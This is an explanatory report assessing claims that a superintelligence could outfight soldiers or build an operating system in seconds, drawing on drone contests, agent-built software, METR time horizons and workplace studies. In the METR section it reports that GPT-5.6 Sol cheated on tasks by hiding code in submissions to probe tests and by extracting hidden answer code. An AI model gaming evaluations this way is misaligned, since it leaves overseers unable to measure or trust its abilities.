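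The range of target recognition in combat has also risen, from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and to two kilometres in good conditions. A superintelligence would presumably do much better with the same camera, but it would still have to see a soldier to aim at one, and a person behind a wall or under a roof may not appear in the picture.

### Why machines win some contests

Falco and the racing drones beat people at tasks that shared three features. The aircraft moved so fast that a fraction of a second mattered. The machines also had good information about the few things that decided the result. Falco received the exact position of the other aircraft, and the racing drones had the track layout in advance and looked for square gates of a known size. Finally, developers could simulate the tasks well enough for an AI to practise far more often than a person could in a lifetime.

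None of this required much intelligence. The network that steered the winning drone in 2025 has three layers of 64 artificial neurons each and runs on the drone's own flight controller. A fast enough machine with one narrow skill can already beat the best people at that skill, so a superintelligent robot would very probably aim and shoot faster than any soldier.

An alert platoon is a much harder opponent. The robot would not know in advance how many soldiers there were, where they were hiding or what they planned to do. Speed nearly always helps in a race because the human pilot has to fly through the same gates as the machine, but soldiers don't have to compete with a robot at what it does best. They could retreat, use smoke, call for artillery or wait until the robot's battery ran out.

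A superintelligence could avoid the failures of these systems. Swift couldn't recover from a crash because its developers had not trained it to, and Kim could exploit the habits of an AI that did not notice what he was doing. A superintelligence would notice, and it could also prepare for bad lighting and change its tactics halfway through a fight. Better judgement would help less with the limits of the robot's body, such as how much armour it can carry or how quickly it can turn. The contests support the idea that a robot could be much better than a soldier at particular skills, but not that it could be hundreds or thousands of times as effective in a fight.

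### What faster command could change

A superintelligence might be more useful as a commander than as a fighter. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, works out what is happening, decides and acts. In his theory, the faster side can keep changing the situation before the other responds. DeMay and colleagues expect AI systems to fight future battles "at machine speeds", though working with people rather than replacing them. If a platoon leader takes ten minutes to understand a report and give an order, and a machine takes one second, the machine can redirect its forces many times before the platoon first reacts.

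Ukraine already uses computers to speed up parts of this cycle. According to The Decoder, a network of microphones called Zvook recognises drones by their sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports them within 12 seconds. Its false alarm rate is 1.6%. Another system, Griselda, transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian messages, and its founder says it does 99% of the work people used to do on them.

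The Zvook figures also show that an even faster computer might add little. Sound takes 14 seconds to travel 4.8 kilometres, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes almost three minutes. If the 12 seconds of processing start when the sound arrives, the defenders get about two and a half minutes of warning, and instant processing would give them 12 seconds more.

Moving forces takes longer still. If a commander takes ten minutes to decide on an attack and the robots then drive five kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour, the operation takes 40 minutes. An instant decision would cut that to 30. Faster command would make more difference if the forces were already in place, such as drones circling above a platoon, and a coordinated attack could well be over in minutes.

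Planning a battle may also be harder to automate than flying a plane. After the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, Tim Grayson of DARPA called dogfighting a "closed-world problem" that AI can learn well, and said that machines were still a long way from managing a battle. He was judging the machines of that time, which predated today's language models. A superintelligence would by definition plan better than any human officer, so the more serious objections are those that would apply however well it planned.

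The first is jamming. A commander that thinks a million times faster than a person still depends on links to its sensors and weapons, and an opponent can block radio signals. Drones that guide themselves over the last stretch are less vulnerable, but when jammed they can't tell the commander what they have found or receive a new plan. A robot that does everything itself avoids this problem, but it can see only what its own sensors detect.

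Deception also works against fast machines. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test in which eight US Marines had to approach a robot from 300 metres away and touch it undetected. Engineers had spent days training its detection system to recognise Marines as they walked around. Two Marines somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a small tree. All eight succeeded. A superintelligence would surely recognise people moving under a box, but soldiers could use better decoys. When both sides know about decoys, even an excellent observer has to spend time checking what is real or risk acting on a decoy.

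Speed can also be dangerous for the side that has it. Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and escalate a conflict before people can intervene. He compares it to the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Governments that take this risk seriously may require a person to approve attacks, which would then have to wait until that person understood the situation.

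Supply and terrain limit a military force no matter how fast its commander makes decisions. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told CNN that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry. They can get stuck, lose their signal behind a hill or run out of power. Deccan Herald reports that in the rare cases when uncrewed systems clear a trench, Ukrainian soldiers still have to go there to hold it, or at least to replace the robots' batteries.

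## Large programs that AI agents have built

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts on a laptop. This is the closest real case to the claim that a superintelligent robot could write an operating system in seconds.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, one Anthropic engineer gave the model the task, and it started from an empty folder. The subagents then wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock. The finished system does much more than the first version of Linux did. It has its own kernel, stores files permanently, and can use the laptop's keyboard, disk and network. It also shows programs in windows and comes with an installer, a login screen and some built-in Claude functions.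 Fable is almost certainly too large to run on a laptop, so those functions presumably contact Anthropic's servers, which would mean the networking works.

The Russian technology site CNews says the system resembles Windows 10, with a start menu at the bottom left and a clock at the bottom right (*Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео*). It compares the eight days with the months or years that Google, Apple and Microsoft take to produce a new version. But those companies' systems have to run old programs and work on a huge range of devices, while Anthropic has described only a prototype on one laptop.

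A day after the announcement, CNews reported that Anthropic had not released the system or its source code. The company had also not specified the laptop's configuration, the programming language, or how much memory and disk space the system needs. The number of lines of code, the cost and the failures during development are also unknown. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have examined the system since. The AI Security Institute, METR and other outside evaluators tested the Fable 5.2 model before its release, but did not test the operating system.

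It is also unclear how much the engineer did. CNews says that nobody took part after the task was set. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* says only that an engineer set the task and that the agents worked on it for eight days. That would still be true if the engineer had answered a few questions or restarted a stuck run.

If 1,000 agents worked continuously for eight days, they did 8,000 agent-days of work, or about 22 agent-years. The true figure could be much lower, because some agents may have worked only briefly. An agent-year can include far more working hours than a person-year, since an agent can work all 8,760 hours of the year and a person works fewer than 2,000.

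The cost also has a rough upper limit. Fable 5.1 produces about 62 tokens a second, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster, or about 80 tokens a second. A thousand agents writing nonstop at that speed would produce 55 billion tokens in eight days, which would cost $2.2 million at the public price of $40 per million tokens. Reading existing code would add to the cost, but any time agents spent waiting would reduce it, and Anthropic pays less than its customers do.

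### From eight days to one minute

Eight days is 11,520 minutes, or 691,200 seconds. The machine would have to be 11,520 times faster to do the same work in one minute, which means halving the time about 13.5 times. Finishing in ten seconds would take about 16 halvings, and finishing in one second would take more than 19.

The growth of time horizons doesn't show when a model will write an operating system in a minute. Cutting an eight-day run to one minute would take about 13.5 halvings, but doubling the time horizon doesn't necessarily halve the time a model takes, because horizons measure how long tasks take a skilled person. Longer horizons can even lead to longer runs. An older model might have gone hopelessly wrong on the second day, while Fable 5.2 could make use of all eight days.

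Estimating when an AI could write an operating system in one minute would require timing successive models as they built the same system and passed the same test. Anthropic's project provides only one timing, which isn't enough to show a trend. The company also may not have been trying to work quickly, so Fable 5.2 might have been able to finish in less than eight days.

Agents could work faster if they produced tokens faster. If the agents had spent all eight days writing at normal speed, Anthropic's fast mode would have cut that to 3.2 days. At GPT-5.6 Sol's top speed of 750 tokens a second, the work would have taken 20.5 hours. Even at the 17,000 tokens a second that Taalas gets from a small model, it would have taken 54 minutes.

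These figures are too low because the agents also had to compile the code, start the system and wait for tests. In the office and engineering tasks that Cerebras timed, external time was about 12% of the original total. Nobody has published the share for this job, but if it was the same, about 23 hours of the eight days would remain however fast the model became. The whole job could take a minute only if all the waiting that can't overlap fit into that minute, including at least one start-up to show that the system works.

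Another project from the same announcement shows external time more clearly. From a one-paragraph prompt, Fable 5.2 designed three electronic devices: a home voice assistant, a USB speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet. Each circuit board was ready for manufacture in less than a day, according to CNews. The company Diode then had to make the boards, and its engineers tested and assembled the devices with instructions from the model. All three worked without further changes. A faster model would not have sped up the manufacturing.

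### More agents

Using more agents can also save time. If the work divided perfectly, 11.5 million agents could do in one minute what 1,000 did in eight days. Each would write about 480 lines at 80 tokens a second and would have no time to read the other agents' code.

Two earlier projects show that real work is far from perfectly divisible among agents. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, described an experiment in which agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 built a web browser. Cursor had first given all the agents equal status and let them claim tasks from a shared file. Each agent locked the file while changing it, and the others had to wait, so twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Removing the locks reduced the waiting, but with no agent in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

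Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which decided what needed doing, and workers, each of which did only its assigned task. With this arrangement, hundreds of agents worked on the browser for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code.

Outside developers soon found that the published code did not compile. They also found that it used existing libraries from Servo, an open-source browser project, to read HTML and CSS, the languages of web pages, although Cursor's chief executive had said that the agents built the rendering engine from scratch. Cursor corrected the code within days, and people who then ran the browser saw recognisable pages with visible glitches. Hundreds of agents can write a million lines in a week, but the number of lines is a poor measure of whether a program works.

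The other project was a C compiler, which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in February 2026. Sixteen agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in about 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks. Carlini did not write the compiler's code, but he put a lot of work into the tests and the environment the agents ran in. The compiler could build a version of Linux that started on three types of processor.

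At first the agents could easily work in parallel, because each could choose a different test from hundreds of small failing ones. But compiling Linux was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

Carlini worked around this with GCC, a compiler in development since the 1980s. GCC compiled most of the files in Linux, chosen at random, and the new compiler did the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled. Different agents could then look for different faults in different files. The method requires an existing program that does the same job correctly, which the builders of an original operating system may not have.

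The project cost just under $20,000. At the same cost per agent per day, 1,000 agents working for eight days would cost about $700,000, well below the $2.2 million ceiling for the operating system. This comparison is loose because Opus 4.6 was a cheaper model.

Carlini acknowledged several faults in the compiler. It relied on GCC for a piece of code that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Outsiders quickly found more problems. On some computers, the compiler could not build even a program that prints "Hello, world", because it failed to find standard files.

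### Fewer drafts

A superintelligence might need much less than eight days for the compiler project, because most of what the agents wrote was not finished code. They produced about 140 million output tokens, but the finished 100,000 lines contain only about one million, assuming ten tokens a line. The rest were reasoning, drafts, corrections and messages. A machine that wrote every line correctly the first time, without writing out any reasoning, would produce only about 1/140 as many tokens.

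Nobody knows this ratio for Anthropic's operating system, so the table assumes it is the same. It also assumes that the work divides among the agents as well as before and that nothing has to wait.

| Tokens a second per agent | Same number of tokens | 1/140 as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (Fable 5.2, estimated) | 8 days | 1 h 22 min |
| 200 (fast mode) | 3.2 days | 33 min |
| 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast) | 20 h 30 min | 8 min 47 s |
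| 17,000 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 54 min | 23 s |

The last figure is 23 seconds, so the factor of 11,520 is less implausible than it looks. But this estimate combines the speed of a small, weak model with better programming than anyone has ever managed. It also leaves out external time, which matters far more when the job is this short. One hour of unavoidable testing would be half a percent of the eight days, but it would make the 23-second job more than 150 times longer.

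A superintelligence could avoid much of the testing if it made fewer mistakes, since every correction requires another compilation and test. That would shorten external time, which faster thinking alone can't do. How much testing it could avoid depends on why the agents needed so many tests. If they were mainly correcting careless errors, a better programmer could skip most of the tests, but if they were finding out how a particular laptop behaved, even a perfect programmer would have had to run some.

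### Work that people had already done

A project that starts from an empty folder is less independent of human work than it sounds, because the model has learned from existing operating systems. In the other large projects, agents also had human work to copy, build on or check their own against.

| Project | Time | Result | Existing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | About a week | More than 1 million lines | Libraries for reading web pages |
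| C compiler | Two weeks | 100,000 lines | GCC and its tests |
| Port of Bun | 11 days | 535,496 lines | The original program and its tests |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 30 hours | A proof that a computer can check | A published proof |

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust at nearly 49,000 lines a day. That is far faster than people write code, but a port is an unusually favourable task. The old program already settles what the new one should do, which removes much of what Brooks called the essential difficulty. The agents can also compare the two programs, and a difference in behaviour probably means that something has gone wrong.

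Fable 5.2 did similar work on a smaller scale when it helped rewrite a software service from Python into Rust. The new version starts up around 26 times faster, according to Business Today. That figure measures the speed of the finished service, not how quickly the model wrote it. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* describes the service as critical and already in production.

Models have also worked on programs larger than Linux. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the payments company Stripe had used the model on 50 million lines of Ruby code and had reported that the model compressed months of engineering into days. Doing two months of work in two days would be 30 times as fast as people. But nearly all of that code already existed, so the example shows only that the model can change a very large program, not that it can write one.

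The mathematical project comes closest to having no physical delays. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and human mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean, in enough detail for a program to check every step. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project to formalise a proof of the theorem, with funding for five years.

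Anthropic says that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents converted an existing proof in 30 hours, which is at most 30,000 agent-hours, or about 3.4 agent-years. People helped very little, according to Mint and to InfoCity's *Тысяча ИИ-агентов и новая ОС* (2026). Besides the existing proof, the agents probably used Mathlib, the large library of formal mathematics that Lean's users have written over many years.

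A result like this is much easier for outsiders to trust than an operating system. Anyone with the files can run Lean on them and then needs to confirm only that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly and that the proof contains no extra assumptions. Wiles's first version had a serious gap that took more than a year to find and repair. Lean rejects a proof with a gap unless the proof explicitly assumes the missing step.

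The job also needed no laptop, factory or customer, yet it took 1,800 minutes. Cutting that to one minute would mean halving the time almost 11 times. Present agents are therefore far from finishing a large project in seconds, even when the work is purely digital and a program can check every step.

### Operating systems whose code is public

At least one operating system written largely by an AI model predates Anthropic's prototype. In March 2026 a GitHub user called Viralcode published Vib-OS, which was made by vibe coding, in which a person describes what they want and a model writes the code. According to CNews, Vib-OS starts, has windows that look like those of macOS, and can run games. CNews does not report how long it took to build or what it cost. It was still under development in November. A working prototype was therefore possible about eight months before Fable 5.2, which suggests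 that getting a system to start and draw windows is no longer the hard part of building one.

LiberNT is a more ambitious project, whose developers want to replace Windows with a free system that runs the same programs. They started from ReactOS, which had been in development since the 1990s, and have since replaced its boot loader, graphics, memory manager and kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Developer vibe codes Windows 11 alternative operating system* reports that AI helps to write and review the code, but a person reviews everything it writes and runs the tests before the team accepts a change. A team that works this way can't finish an operating system in seconds, whatever model it uses, because a person has to read every line.

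The LiberNT team says that its system beat Windows in 112 of 132 speed tests, sometimes by more than 2,000%, and was at worst 28% slower. The developers ran the tests themselves on a Mac, where Windows 11 presumably ran in a virtual machine. Speed is also only one of the things users need. The Tom's Hardware writer had not yet tried the system but hoped that Firefox, Word and an old copy of Photoshop would run without trouble. The code and some disk images are public, so outsiders can test it.

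Outsiders found serious faults in the browser and the compiler within days of seeing the code. If they have found none in Anthropic's operating system, that is probably because they have not yet been able to examine it.

### What one success can show

If Anthropic's description is accurate, agents can build an operating system with these features in eight days. But a company's report of a single project doesn't show how often such projects fail, because the company chooses which projects to announce.

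If Anthropic tried only once and succeeded, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%, by the usual 95% standard. If it made ten attempts and reported the best, the result would be even weaker evidence of reliability. Anthropic gave no count of attempts and successes for operating systems, but the same announcement includes one for a biological task. Mythos 5.2, a version of the model with fewer restrictions, accurately predicted the structures of 28 of the 34 virus shells it attempted.

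Customers' statements don't include a success rate either. Tom Pritchard, an engineer at the shopping platform Shopify, told Anthropic that after a few turns of refining an idea, he could "almost always" leave Fable 5.2 to complete it with little intervention. He didn't count how often this worked, and his usual tasks are presumably much smaller than an operating system. He also needed those first few turns to settle what he wanted, and a claim about seconds leaves out that time. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the testimonials still read as if an AI had written them, though he finds them more substantial than they used to be. He recommends the model for difficult and long tasks anyway.

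Independent users give a more mixed picture. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, used Fable 5.2 before its launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but says it still falls well behind people in important areas of many tasks. These gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. An operating system could easily have such gaps. Readers could not tell from a list of features whether the file storage survives a power cut, whether the network code lets intruders in, or whether the installer works on a second laptop.

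## Coding benchmarks and workplace studies

Benchmarks can show how often agents succeed, which a single project can't, because they give many models the same tasks and grade every attempt the same way. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known benchmark of time horizons, which rate a model by how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. Other researchers have studied companies and open-source projects to find out how much of this ability turns into finished software.

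### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. For most tasks, it hires specialists in software, machine learning or security, with an average of about five years' experience, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the human time for a task as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

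METR then runs the model six times on each task and grades the attempts automatically. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. One way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 0.8.

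The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. If *k* is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is four hours and the 99% horizon is less than ten minutes. With a smaller *k*, the gaps are wider. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate to the others. Someone who says a machine "could write an operating system" probably means that it would nearly always succeed, and the 50% horizon greatly overstates the length of the tasks a machine can do that reliably.

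A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, some of which a model completes far more reliably than others. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with only some tasks.

A horizon doesn't measure how long the machine itself works. METR doesn't report that time exactly because it depends heavily on the company running the model and the software around it. METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. They take fewer steps, look up less, and often write in one go what a person would write in stages. If an agent is four times faster, for example, it finishes a task that takes a person 16 hours in four hours.

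METR's figure of several times human speed is far below the speed needed to write an operating system in seconds. Ken Thompson spent a month, or about 160 working hours, on the first Unix, so a machine would have to work 57,600 times faster than he did to write it in ten seconds. METR's figure isn't an upper limit, because METR didn't design its tasks to find the fastest possible agent.

Horizons measure the length of work that can't easily be split among agents, which a count of agents or lines of code can miss. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand agents could do them all at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where extra agents help least because each repair reveals another problem.

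### From seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. The table adds METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol and a figure for GPT-6 Astra from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal credits the Astra figure to the news site The Information.

| Model | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|
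| GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11 hours to more than 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (reported November 2026) | About a working week |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months, and Faisal gives 3.6. In a year, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate and tenfold at Faisal's.

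If the faster trend continued, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working month in about seven months. A model might then complete about half of the well-specified tasks that take a skilled person as long as Thompson spent on Unix, though each could still take the model hours or days.

The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. According to Lee, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could show its upper limit. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

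Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more of it than in any other public model tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
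|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends entirely on how METR scores the cheating. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says this requirement didn't change its conclusions.

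How long the tasks take people is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates the horizons with this uncertainty included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, which could distort the doubling time.

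Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 fell in that easy range, so it probably looks more impressive than it was. This does not apply to the later growth from 3 hours to 12.

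### Work that a program can't grade

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a program can check. The people METR times are new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. Someone who already knows a project may do the same work much faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a regular employee's full day of work. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

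In November 2026 METR added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update, which concerns whether AI can speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

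Newsroom America suggests a reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can quickly check success. A computer can easily check whether code passes a test, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. Designing an operating system involves both kinds of problem. A test can show that a file survives a restart, but a bad division between the kernel and its drivers may not cause trouble until somebody adds the hundredth device.

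The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests. He finds that the length of tasks AI could complete at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

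Studies of real work are closer to what most people want to know about, but they are less controlled. People choose which tasks to give a model and may choose harder ones as it improves, which could keep its success rate flat. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

### One company's attempt to double its output

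Passing a test is only one step towards delivering software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and merge into the main program.

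He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not account for all of that, because other things at the company also changed. When they compared developers who had adopted AI with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Estimates of the average effect of adopting it range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the two lowest are not clearly different from zero. The company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

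The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, even though a target like this gives them a reason to. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were therefore probably producing more code, but nobody measured how useful it was.

Checking the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without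 comment.

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes after this shift, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse. However, this measure would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain later.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without leaving a comment. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments.

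Doubling the number of changes a month doesn't necessarily halve the time each one takes. He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took 22% longer, from the first saved change to the end of the process, than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This comparison excludes any time AI saved before that first change was recorded, and the AI-written changes may have been more complicated. But a tool that speeds up writing can evidently lengthen the queue for the next step. In terms of *T* = *W*/*s* + *E*, thinking faster reduced *W*/*s* for each change but may have increased *E*, because more changes were waiting for the same people.

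### From lines of code to releases

A much larger study found that the gains shrink at each stage between writing code and publishing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public data from GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of AI use to study more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before many people used these tools.

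The table gives their estimates for developers who used all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version of a program that people can install.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
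|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much faster coding could increase releases. Suppose AI makes one part of the work 2.8 times faster, as the figure for commits suggests, and leaves the rest unchanged. For releases to rise to 1.3 times the original rate, that part must have taken up about 36% of the original time. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases to only 1.56 times the original rate. If the speedup is instead 17.3 times, the figure for lines of code, the limit is 1.32 times, which developers have almost reached.

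Demirer and colleagues use a more general model, in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort, and at one or above, enough code could raise output without limit. In the simplest version of such a model, code and effort have equal weight and the effort stays fixed. If the amount of code is *x* times what it was, output becomes

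*y* = (½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%.

The gains shrink again when software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and writing code faster would fix neither problem.

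### Other reasons for the gap

Slow adoption partly explains the modest gains at the company that He and colleagues studied. Developers submitted only about 12% more pull requests when they first started using AI, but about twice as many after nine months. A short study would have found a much smaller effect. Practice may account for some of the increase, but the models also improved during those months, and the most productive developers tended to use AI more.

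That explanation fits Demirer and colleagues' results less well, because the figures for commits and releases both concern developers who had already adopted the tools. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, shows the same pattern, raising lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. This makes it less likely that releases lag behind only because new code takes months to reach users.

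The counts may also exaggerate the gap. AI can write more lines than a job needs, so 17.3 times as much code may not be 17.3 times as much useful work. A team can put more improvements into each release instead of releasing more often, in which case a 30% rise in releases understates how much more users receive.

AI may also help less with old code. At the company with the doubling target, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could have been chance. The older projects also used older technology, so age may not be the cause. If AI does help less with old code, the gains there are limited by how little it speeds up the writing, even before anyone reviews the result.

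METR saw the same difficulty in a 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers working on mature projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had. The trial tested early-2025 tools, so its result no longer describes what AI can do. A follow-up with newer tools suggested a speedup, but METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. If they withheld the tasks where AI helped most, the follow-up would underestimate AI's effect.

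Controlled experiments on isolated tasks have found larger gains, with developers finishing 21% to 56% faster, according to He and colleagues. This fits the idea that AI helps most when a job is self-contained and nobody else has to do anything with the result.

People spend much of the external time in these workplaces checking code, deciding what to release and learning about new programs. A superintelligence couldn't shorten this time by thinking faster, but people could remove some of it by trusting the machine, so it isn't a fixed minimum in the way that the time for a physical hardware test can be. The company in He and colleagues' study had already begun to let AI review and approve some changes automatically.

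These studies count less against the claim about writing an operating system in seconds if the system only has to run a few chosen programs on an emulator, because nobody needs to review it and most of the delays in these workplaces don't apply. People would also have to check a system that a hospital or bank would install, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, they were already struggling to keep up with code from a model that was far from superintelligent.

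## Why forecasters disagree about rapid jumps

Fable 5.2 took eight days to build its prototype, and many of the delays in the workplace studies came from people checking code they had reason to distrust. A much better model might remove both problems. The two claims therefore depend partly on whether AI could advance from its present abilities to superintelligence within months. That would be a capability jump, a large gain in a short time by past standards.

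Forecasters disagree widely about timing. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in the magazine Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. Six months earlier, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected a less demanding milestone around 2050.

### How progress could feed on itself

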